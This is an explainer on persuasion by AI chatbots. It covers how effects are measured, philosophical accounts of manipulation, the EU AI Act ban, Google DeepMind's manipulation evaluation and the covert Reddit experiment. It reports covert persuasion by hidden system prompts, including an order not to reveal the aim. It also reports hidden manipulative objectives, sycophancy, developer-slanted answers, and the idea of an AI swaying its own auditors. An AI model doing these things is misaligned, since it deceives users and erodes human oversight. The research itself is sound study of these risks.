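# Harms from AI Persuasion to Beliefs, Ideology and Self-Understanding

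## What AI persuasion is and how its effects are measured

AI persuasion occurs when an artificial intelligence system changes people's attitudes, beliefs or actions by communicating with them. Most research on it concerns chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. AI persuasion need not be harmful, since a chatbot can talk someone out of a false belief. But the same ability could leave people with false beliefs, narrow the range of political views in a society, or distort how people understand themselves. Researchers have good evidence on short-term changes in attitude but much less on changes in ideology or self-understanding, partly because they usually compare ratings people give just before and just after a chat, a method best suited to measuring attitudes.

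Anna, a fictional British voter, joins an online study. She reads a proposal that the government should pay every adult a basic income, whether or not they work, and rates her support at 35 out of 100. She then tells a chatbot that people would stop working. It answers almost at once with results from trials abroad, an estimate of the cost and a comparison with the state pension. She objects twice more, gets a few hundred words back each time, and after ten minutes rates the proposal again, at 55. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure with almost 77,000 British adults, whose persuasive chats lasted nine minutes on average. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) quotes a Trump supporter in a similar study about a candidate rather than a policy. After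 the chatbot described Kamala Harris's record in California, the supporter wrote that "she is starting to look really trustworthy".

### How a chatbot comes to argue a case

The chatbot in such a study runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce language. In the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing, and so picks up grammar, facts and the usual arguments on most sides of most questions. It learns to behave like an assistant only in post-training, the further training that shapes how the model responds.

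Developers can post-train a model specifically to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods. In the first, they trained models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from an earlier round, so that the models would copy what had worked. In the second, they used about 56,000 conversations to train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would persuade the reader. The chatbot then drafted a dozen or more replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

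A system prompt is a much simpler tool, because changing it requires no training. It is a set of instructions that the chatbot's operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) printed the full prompt they used, which they took from Hackenburg and colleagues. It instructed the model to win the user over to an assigned policy and to lead with evidence the user was unlikely to know. It also included the instruction "Do NOT tell the user that your goal is to persuade them."

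### What can change in a person

Anna's move from 35 to 55 is a change of attitude, meaning how far she agrees with or favours something. She may also have changed a belief, something she takes to be true about the world. Before the chat she thought that people on a basic income give up work, and afterwards she thinks that most of them carry on. A belief can be accurate or inaccurate in a way that an attitude cannot, and one can change without the other. Anna could accept all the chatbot's figures and still oppose the policy because she thinks people ought to earn their income. She could also come to favour it because she was told about a trial that never took place.

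An ideology is a connected set of values and beliefs through which a person judges many political questions. Suppose Anna talks to a chatbot for months and comes to believe that a society owes everyone a living, whatever they do. She will then judge proposals on housing, sickness benefits and inheritance tax differently, including ones no chatbot ever raised with her. Her self-understanding, meaning her view of her own character, feelings, motives, values and life story, could also change. She might conclude that her old opposition to a basic income had little to do with fairness and came from resentment of her unemployed brother. That may be a real insight or a story the chatbot supplied, and Anna can't check it against official statistics.

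These differences affect what researchers can find out. They can measure a change in attitude with a rating from 0 to 100, and a change in belief with a factual question that has a known answer. To detect a new ideology, they would need to ask many questions over a long period. For self-understanding, it is often unclear what the accurate answer would be.

Researchers define the key terms differently. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, cite an older distinction by the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues, who called a person's usual answer to a specific question an opinion and an inclination to approach or avoid something an attitude. By that standard Anna's 55 is an opinion, though experimenters now mostly call it an attitude. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, defines persuasion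 much more broadly, including shifts in emotion, attention and identity as well as outright deception. Others would classify deception as manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it, though that definition is also disputed.

### Where the influence comes from

Anna's chatbot argued for a basic income because somebody had instructed it to. In ordinary life, the instruction could come from a third party, such as a campaign, company or government using a model someone else built. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented their chatbot to participants as outreach from a campaign for the policy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public.

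A model's developer can also slant its answers for everyone who uses the product. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, treat the episode as a crude example of what a company could do more quietly by having its chatbot favour some sources or arguments over others. They imitated the quieter approach in an experiment, using a hidden system prompt to make an otherwise ordinary assistant argue against each user's existing view of a basic income, at most once in any relevant conversation. This is stealth persuasion, in which a chatbot appears to be a normal assistant and does not disclose its aim.

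A model's slant can also show in what it refuses to argue. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested their set-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused in five of ten runs to campaign for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". After they softened the wording, it complied in ten of ten runs. The refusals alone do not establish whether OpenAI intended them or whether they were an accidental result of training.

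Burtell and Woodside leave intent out of their definition of AI persuasion because unintended influence is common. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job in 2022 was to check whether LaMDA, a conversational model, used discriminatory language. Over many conversations, Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, though Google had never wanted it to convince anyone of that. A more everyday example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which can result from training on users' approval. If Anna had opened by praising the basic income, a sycophantic chatbot might have agreed with her and left her more certain of her view.

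Finally, a model might persuade people in pursuit of an aim that neither its developer nor its user gave it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention that such a system could sway the judgement of the people who audit it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a related fear that an AI which cannot yet act in the world by itself could convince humans to act for it. Experiments bear on this only indirectly because, as Velez and colleagues observe, nearly all the evidence comes from chatbots instructed to persuade, which doesn't establish whether a model would do so unasked.

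### Early warnings

Concern about persuasive AI predates most experiments on it. From about 2020, writers on LessWrong and other online forums about AI risk warned that AI persuasion could do serious damage before AI surpassed people in most other respects. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued that it could entrench ideologies. By 2023 the concern had reached academic conferences, where Burtell and Woodside warned that highly persuasive systems might contribute to humanity losing control of its future. That October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced by Tadepalli that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "very strange outcomes". Altman did not define superhuman persuasion in the post. Linch proposes a demanding standard under which a system must be clearly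 better than the best human persuaders in several important respects, and gives Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation as one example of such a persuader. Beating skilled debaters in short text chats would not meet this standard.

### How experiments measure persuasion

Anna's 20-point change doesn't by itself show that the chatbot persuaded her. The question alone might have made her reconsider, or she might have moved the slider carelessly or tried to please the researchers. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to know what she would have answered without the persuasion. No one can observe that for a single person, so they compare groups.

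These experiments begin by randomly assigning each participant to either the persuasive conversation or a control group. With enough participants, the groups will be about equal in age, party loyalty and stubbornness, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, with about 500 people in each of three groups, found average starting attitudes of 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3, differences well within what chance produces. Dropout can make the groups less comparable. If some people leave because the chatbot irritates them, those who remain will look more persuadable than the group that started. In the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, between 3.5% and 5% of participants dropped out after the matching stage, and in two of the four studies the rate differed between conditions. The researchers therefore calculated how much the missing answers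 could have changed their comparison of AI with human persuaders.

The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In an active control, the control group chats with an AI too, but about something harmless. *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots affect policy views, had its control group chat about travel. Half of its twelve policy topics concerned interactions between people and chatbots, so using a chatbot might in itself have changed participants' views. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, instead gave control participants an unrelated video or a blank page. The persuasive effect measured this way includes any effect of simply chatting with an AI.

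Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the effect of a notice about a persuasive chatbot, so their control group used the same chatbot without seeing the notice. The 12.6-point rise they report for that group is a change from before to after using the chatbot, and the study had no group without the chatbot to compare it with.

Most of these teams also preregister their studies, which means they file their hypotheses and planned analysis in a public registry before collecting data. Without that commitment, a researcher could run dozens of comparisons and report only the few with favorable results. Analyses added later can still be useful, but they deserve less weight, and careful authors label them "post hoc".

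The arithmetic is simple, and invented numbers will do. A thousand people rate the basic income at 44 on average. Half of them then talk to a persuasive chatbot and half talk to a chatbot about holidays. Afterwards the treated group averages 58 and the control group 45. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two final averages:

58 − 45 = 13 points

The treated group rose by 14 points, but the control group rose by 1 point without any persuasion, so researchers subtract that point. On a 0–100 scale, they usually write the result as 13 percentage points.

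Other studies use five-point or seven-point scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers scatter around the average; in a bell-shaped distribution about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of it. If the ratings here have a standard deviation of 30 points, the effect is

13 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.43 standard deviations

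The same shift in points gives a larger standardized effect when participants disagreed less to begin with. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had a standard deviation of 25.7 points before the chat and 27.1 after it. Dividing the 13-point shift by 25.7 gives an effect of 0.51 standard deviations.

The estimated difference also varies by chance from one sample to the next, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 1.9 points. That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9.3 to 16.7. Researchers can narrow the interval by adjusting for each person's starting attitude. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed in their planning that starting attitudes would explain 45% of the variation in final ones. Under that assumption, the interval shrinks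 to about 10.2 to 15.8 with no extra participants.

An average effect of 13 percentage points on a rating scale could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, or that a quarter of people moved by 52 and the rest stayed put, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Velez and colleagues report the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation as 0.36 standard deviations, 0.49 points on a five-point scale and, in a post hoc calculation, 21 percentage points in a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Since a scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, 0.49 is about 12% of its length. The vote figure is much larger, presumably because many people were close enough to switching sides that a modest shift in opinion would change their vote.

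All this assumes that the treated group heard the argument. That holds in a survey experiment, because the researchers arrange the conversation. In a field experiment, people use a chatbot for their own purposes over days or weeks, and some never discuss the topic. The average effect across everyone assigned to the persuasive chatbot then includes people who never heard the argument. If that average is 2 points and half the group heard the argument, the average effect on those who heard it is 4 points, provided that assignment had no effect on the others.

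## When persuasion becomes manipulation

Anna's rating would rise from 35 to 55 whether the chatbot gave her sound evidence or frightened her with an invented story. Most people would say the chatbot manipulated her only if it used the invented story. Philosophers have been trying to define the difference since the 1970s. They broadly agree that manipulation is neither rational persuasion, which gives someone reasons to weigh, nor coercion, which leaves someone only one reasonable choice. They disagree about what makes other kinds of influence manipulative, and the answer affects which chatbots researchers should worry about or regulators should ban.

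### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential definition of manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The vulnerabilities include biases that most people share, such as following the crowd, and personal ones, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money. By this standard, a cafeteria that puts its healthiest food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it influences people openly and helps them think.

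Plenty of manipulation happens in full view. A teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide the nagging or its aim, and the parent who gives in knows why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), last revised in March 2026, raises this case along with peer pressure and guilt trips. Susser and colleagues suspect that overt guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert manipulation. They argue that someone who notices an influence can take it into account like any other fact. That seems right about a clumsy guilt trip, but it is less convincing about nagging, which works by wearing the parent down and doesn't depend on going unnoticed.

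In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some participants used an interface that highlighted manipulative wording, named the tactic and revealed the aim it might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people who saw no disclosures, so concealment probably matters a great deal to this kind of influence. But the disclosures also warned people that the chatbot might be working against them, which could lead anyone to discount even its sound advice.

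Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would fit hypnosis and subliminal advertising if they worked as well as people imagine, but it doesn't fit Iago, who manipulates Othello by planting evidence for him to reason from. It would also mean that almost no chatbot manipulates people, since a written argument does little to someone who doesn't read and understand it. A broader version counts any non-rational influence as bypassing reason, but this makes graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview manipulative. Some philosophers therefore hold that manipulation damages a person's reasoning without bypassing it. Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that a manipulator exploits someone's ability to respond to reasons so that they respond badly.

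*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms they ought to meet. Beliefs should be true, and a person making a decision should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Suppose Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack brings up Jill's fear of losing her job so that she will be too anxious to argue. Everything he says is true, and Jill may see what he is doing, but he is still manipulating her because he wants her fear to affect a decision it has nothing to do with. Describing a famine vividly so that someone gives the victims' suffering its proper weight also works through emotion, but Noggle doesn't count it as manipulation.

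Noggle judges influence by what the influencer believes is right for the other person, so a sincere influencer never manipulates. The philosopher Gillian Brock objected with the case of a sincere advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion. For example, an advertiser might honestly believe that a car makes its owner youthful and attractive, and sell it with music and beautiful actors. Noggle accepts that this advertiser isn't manipulating anyone, just as a person who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying. Many people would still say that the advertisement is manipulative. In 2025 Noggle proposed a broader account, in which manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. This account also covers nagging that makes a parent give in against their better judgement.

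Chatbots make the question of sincerity harder, because a language model may have no view about what Anna ought to believe or feel. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) classes Noggle's earlier theory as influencer-centred, and with a chatbot it is unclear who the influencer is. One solution is to ask whether the resulting belief or emotion is faulty, whatever anyone intended. Another, from the philosopher Michael Klenk, is to define manipulation as influencing people while disregarding whether the method reveals any reasons to them. The reward model of Hackenburg and colleagues comes close to fitting this definition, because it rated replies only by how persuasive they would be.

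### Process harm and outcome harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI output as manipulative if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. It must do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. It must also be likely to undermine the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making. Because the definition depends on likely effects instead of intention, researchers can use it to test a chatbot's text without settling whether the chatbot intends anything.

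El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by the way a person is influenced, whatever they end up believing. Outcome harm follows from what they come to believe or do. Honest persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm. For example, a chatbot might use good evidence to convince someone to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder.

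Manipulation can also benefit the person being manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. She is better off, and the friend may have been right to do it, but an honest way of helping her would still have been preferable. Philosophers call such an act pro tanto wrong, meaning that something counts against it even when other reasons outweigh it.

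Researchers disagree about what makes manipulation objectionable. El-Sayed and colleagues, like Susser and colleagues, point mainly to the loss of autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their own life. *Autonomy and online manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019) argues that people can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that only empirical testing could show that manipulative technology reduces autonomy. If that is right, counting a chatbot's manipulative phrases measures how often it attempts something objectionable, but not any loss of autonomy.

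El-Sayed and colleagues also identified the mechanisms by which a model can persuade and the features that contribute to each. The examples in the last column apply their categories to Anna.

| Mechanism | Some contributing features | What Anna's chatbot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, sycophancy, mirroring | Praise her questions before answering them |
| Anthropomorphism | A human name, first-person speech, simulated feelings | Say that poverty makes it sad |
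| Personalisation | Remembering details, adapting to views or personality | Bring up her unemployed brother |
| Deception and lack of transparency | False identity, fake expertise, believable falsehoods | Claim to be an economist |
| Manipulative strategies | Fear, social pressure, gaslighting, scapegoating | Tell her that all her friends would be ashamed of her |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Anchoring, framing, defaults, cherry-picking | Open with an enormous cost so that the real one seems small |

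Some of these mechanisms are riskier than others. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that personalisation does little harm in itself, because good advice often has to fit the person receiving it, though personalisation can make fearmongering more effective. They see more inherent risk in rapport, because a chatbot that expresses affection suggests it has feelings, which they believe it cannot have. Their companion map of harms covers economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy and autonomy harm. They concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite solid medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same conversation.

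### The test in European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and requires a case-by-case assessment. The wording, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, breaks down into six elements, and a practice must meet all of them:

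1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
3. The objective or the effect is a material distortion of how a person or group behaves.
4. The distortion comes about because the system appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision.
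5. As a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
6. The decision causes significant harm to them, to another person or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

If a chatbot raised Anna's support for a basic income by inventing a successful trial, it would probably meet the second element. It would be much harder to show that her new rating was a decision, or that it did anyone significant harm. A chatbot that invented a deadline to make her put her savings into a worthless fund would violate the ban far more clearly. The ban therefore covers only a small part of what philosophers call manipulation, and it leaves out process harm that has no serious consequences.

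The role of intention is less clear. The second element contains the word "purposefully", while an effect alone satisfies the third. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* cover the provision in detail but aren't binding.

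### Google DeepMind's evaluation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test aimed specifically at manipulation. Researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). They ran nine studies, one for each combination of country and domain (public policy, finance and health).

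Participants first gave a view on a 0–100 scale by rating a national policy, dividing an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or choosing between two fictitious food supplements. About a third then read a set of one-sided information cards. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a covert goal of moving their view in a particular direction. For half of these people, the system prompt told Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics. For the rest, it told Gemini not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy studies, for example, they could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. Participants learned at the end that the groups were fictitious.

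To estimate process harm, the researchers counted eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- making people doubt their environment
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Another language model counted the cues, but only in the policy conversations, where the team had checked its accuracy against human judgements. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the prompt asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when the prompt didn't ask for it and forbade deception.

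More than three times as many replies contained a cue, yet the model was no more successful. In the policy studies, both versions of the chatbot did better than the cards at strengthening beliefs, reversing them and getting people to sign petitions, and the two versions did not differ significantly. The comparison between the versions is the most informative in the evaluation because the researchers randomly assigned people to them and measured both cues and outcomes in the same domain.

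The results in finance and health were less consistent. In finance, the prompt to manipulate made Gemini better at strengthening existing beliefs but no better at reversing them or getting people to invest their bonus. In health, it made Gemini better at reversing beliefs. Without that prompt, Gemini was worse than the health cards at strengthening existing beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that these cards, which took the form of reviews from a focus group, may have been unusually convincing.

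Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether particular cues were associated with successful persuasion. People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the person's environment. These are only correlations. The model may, for instance, have appealed to fear with people who were already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of cues they tested.

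*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with everyday advice. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o about questions such as whether to start investing. In some conditions, the model had a hidden incentive. Four existing methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion produced scores that did not track how far people's beliefs moved.

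Results from India also differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy studies, Indian participants' beliefs strengthened less, but they were more likely to commit to an action, which a measure of attitudes alone would not have shown.

The evaluation provides less evidence about outcome harm. Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically cause real damage, so they used changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy. But someone who moves money from a safe fund to a risky one after hearing a good argument has not obviously been harmed. The researchers call their measure persuasive efficacy because it includes people who changed their minds for good reasons.

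### Hard cases

Suppose Anna's chatbot gives her twenty figures in favour of a basic income, all true, and none against. Hackenburg and colleagues found that packing in information was one of the most effective ways for a chatbot to persuade. On Noggle's 1996 account, it is manipulation to deliberately leave out relevant facts or bury them under irrelevant ones. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among their mechanisms. But Akbulut and colleagues did not count one-sidedness as a manipulative cue, and they gave one-sided material to every participant, including those who only read cards.

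Whether one-sided persuasion is manipulative depends largely on what Anna has reason to expect. People know that a barrister or a campaigner will argue one side, and can allow for it. Anna can do the same if she knows the chatbot belongs to a campaign. But if it looks like an ordinary assistant, as in the stealth persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested, she has no reason to look for the arguments it leaves out.

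A sycophantic chatbot may tell Anna that her half-formed opinion is unusually perceptive without anyone having planned the flattery. Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation, because nobody intended it, and it would not count as manipulation under Noggle's 1996 account either. The definition of El-Sayed and colleagues can include it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a middle course of tracing the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. That seems fairer the longer the problem has been known. It is hard to distinguish a company that wanted the flattery from one that discovers it and leaves it in place because people keep coming back.

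When a chatbot hides that it is an AI, Anna loses information that people rely on when they can't check a claim themselves. A valid argument is no worse for coming from a machine, but "I lived on benefits for three years" is evidence only when it comes from a person who did so. A chatbot that makes such a claim is deceiving her, and deception is manipulation on nearly every account. Merely staying silent about being an AI is a less clear case, though El-Sayed and colleagues see some process harm whenever a model creates a false impression of being human. The EU's AI Act covers this separately from Article 5. Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, as the compliance guide *Risk classification* notes, whether or not concealment would harm anyone.

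In the best-known real case, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some used invented personas, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used a second model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-generated comments, and nobody had consented to take part.

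Posters on the forum award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that between 9% and 18% of the AI comments earned one, depending on the method, compared with about 3% for human users. The forum is a far more natural setting than a paid survey. But the result doesn't show that the AI had better arguments, because the personal experiences it invented may explain part of the difference. People who post on this forum have also already said they are open to changing their minds.

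The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They made it public in April 2025 and complained to the university. Before the study, the university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that it would be exceptionally challenging and advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers argued that disclosure would have ruined the experiment and said they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter review, while Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish. Much of the anger was about process harm, since people who had argued in good faith with a supposed rape survivor objected to being deceived whether or not they had changed their minds.

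### Persuasion that serves people's interests

All these cases involve something hidden, false or faulty. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that most persuasion needs none of this, because the easiest way to get people to do something is to convince them that it is in their interests, and that is easiest when it is true. An honest persuader can then simply show them the evidence.

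Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the job carried little formal power. Johnson treated the Senate's 203 committee seats as things to trade, and persuaded senators to swap until more of them had the seats they wanted. Many disliked and distrusted him, but they came to depend on his deals. Binder compares Johnson to a market maker, a trader who profits by standing between buyers and sellers. A capable AI could do the same for far more people by learning what each of them wants and finding exchanges that no human would spot. Binder expects such an AI to become far more persuasive than any person, even if it never manipulated anyone.

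Binder bases the claim that most persuasion works this way on judgement and the example of Johnson, and offers no measurements. The DeepMind policy results give it modest support, since Gemini persuaded people about as well with far fewer manipulative cues. But the claim fits actions better than opinions. A senator gains something by swapping committees, whereas Anna gains almost nothing by changing her mind about a basic income, and chatbots still shift opinions like hers. A change in ideology or self-understanding is even harder to see as a deal, because it can alter what a person considers to be in their interests.

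Binder thinks honest persuasion can still be dangerous. Suppose an AI offers each person a deal that really does benefit them, and gains a little influence every time. They might all prefer that the AI not become so powerful. But anyone who refuses loses the whole benefit and does almost nothing to slow the AI down, so each has good reason to accept. Nobody has suffered process harm, and an evaluation that counted manipulative cues would find none. Binder suggests that competition between AIs might limit any one AI's influence, but an AI that found slightly better deals could use the proceeds to find even better ones, until the others could no longer compete.

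## How much a conversation with AI changes attitudes, and for how long

A ten-minute conversation with a persuasive chatbot typically moves people's attitude to a policy by around ten points on a 100-point scale. The shift can be much smaller for opinions of a famous politician, and most of the change disappears within a year. These figures come from four sets of experiments published since December 2025, which agree fairly well on the size of the effect but less well on its cause.

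### The size of the effect

The largest study is the British one that Anna's conversation imitates. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average persuasive effect of 9.4 points across all the chatbots and instructions they tried. The effect was 15.2 points among people who, like Anna, initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. The experiments covered 707 political issues and 19 language models, so the result doesn't depend on one topic or one model.

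Conversation with an AI seems to change attitudes more than a written message does. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of chatting with it. A message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved attitudes by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved attitudes by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. But a nine-minute chat contains far more argument than a 200-word message, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the back-and-forth itself.

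Opinions about candidates are harder to shift, at least in the United States. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, covers three national elections. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans placed themselves on a scale from 0 (for Kamala Harris) to 100 (for Donald Trump) and named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two candidates. In the conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the larger shift is about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

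The same method had much larger effects elsewhere. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved supporters of the opposing candidate by about 10 points in the 2025 elections. The biggest shifts were among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. One of the journal's referees put these shifts at 10 to 23 points, depending on the group. Lin and colleagues suspect the effects were smaller in the US presidential race because Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a chatbot could tell them little new. Their other data fit this idea, since people more involved in politics moved less.

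Voting intentions in the American experiment also changed modestly. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points. Nobody knows whether anyone voted differently, because the researchers deliberately explained the experiment to participants before election day. Participants also knew from the start that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study. This could have put them on their guard, or attracted people who enjoy being argued with.

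Lin and colleagues took their figures for advertisements from other people's experiments, which had different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le made the comparison within a single study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, they randomly assigned some of their 12,988 American participants to watch a 30–60 second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. They assigned others to discuss the proposal with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points. All four chatbots raised it by more, with an average increase of 20.3 points.

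The researchers had planned the same test for an advertisement against a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault left a blank page in place of the video. They instead used an estimate from one of their earlier experiments, adjusted for differences between the two groups of people. The advertisement's estimated effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. These figures are based on how many people crossed into support or opposition, so they can't be compared directly with the British ones, which measure movement along a scale. The chatbots also had more time, with a typical conversation containing about 600 words from the AI. A campaign would still care about the result, since few viewers would sit through an advertisement that long.

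### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

The British experiments varied model size and personalization separately, and neither had the largest effect on persuasiveness. People commonly fear that chatbots will become steadily more persuasive as companies build larger models, and that a chatbot which knows someone's age, politics and personality will find the right words to persuade them.

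| What the researchers changed | Extra persuasive effect (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A reward model, added to openly available models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| A reward model, added to commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to lead with facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

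The first row is a forecast from the general trend. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, which each developer had post-trained in its own way. A comparison of two versions of GPT-4o shows why. The March 2025 version was about the same size as the August 2024 version but 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gain than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The gain came from OpenAI's further training, and there is no sign that the company was aiming for it.

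The reward model, which chose among draft replies, worked much better than training a model to imitate successful conversations. Imitation added a statistically insignificant 0.3 points. The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a version of Meta's Llama small enough for modest hardware from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. So a group could build a persuasive chatbot without access to the best models, and without getting past the safeguards that companies build into them.

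The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions, and the most persuasive told the model to supply facts and evidence. Several techniques that psychologists regard well did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. They included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging.

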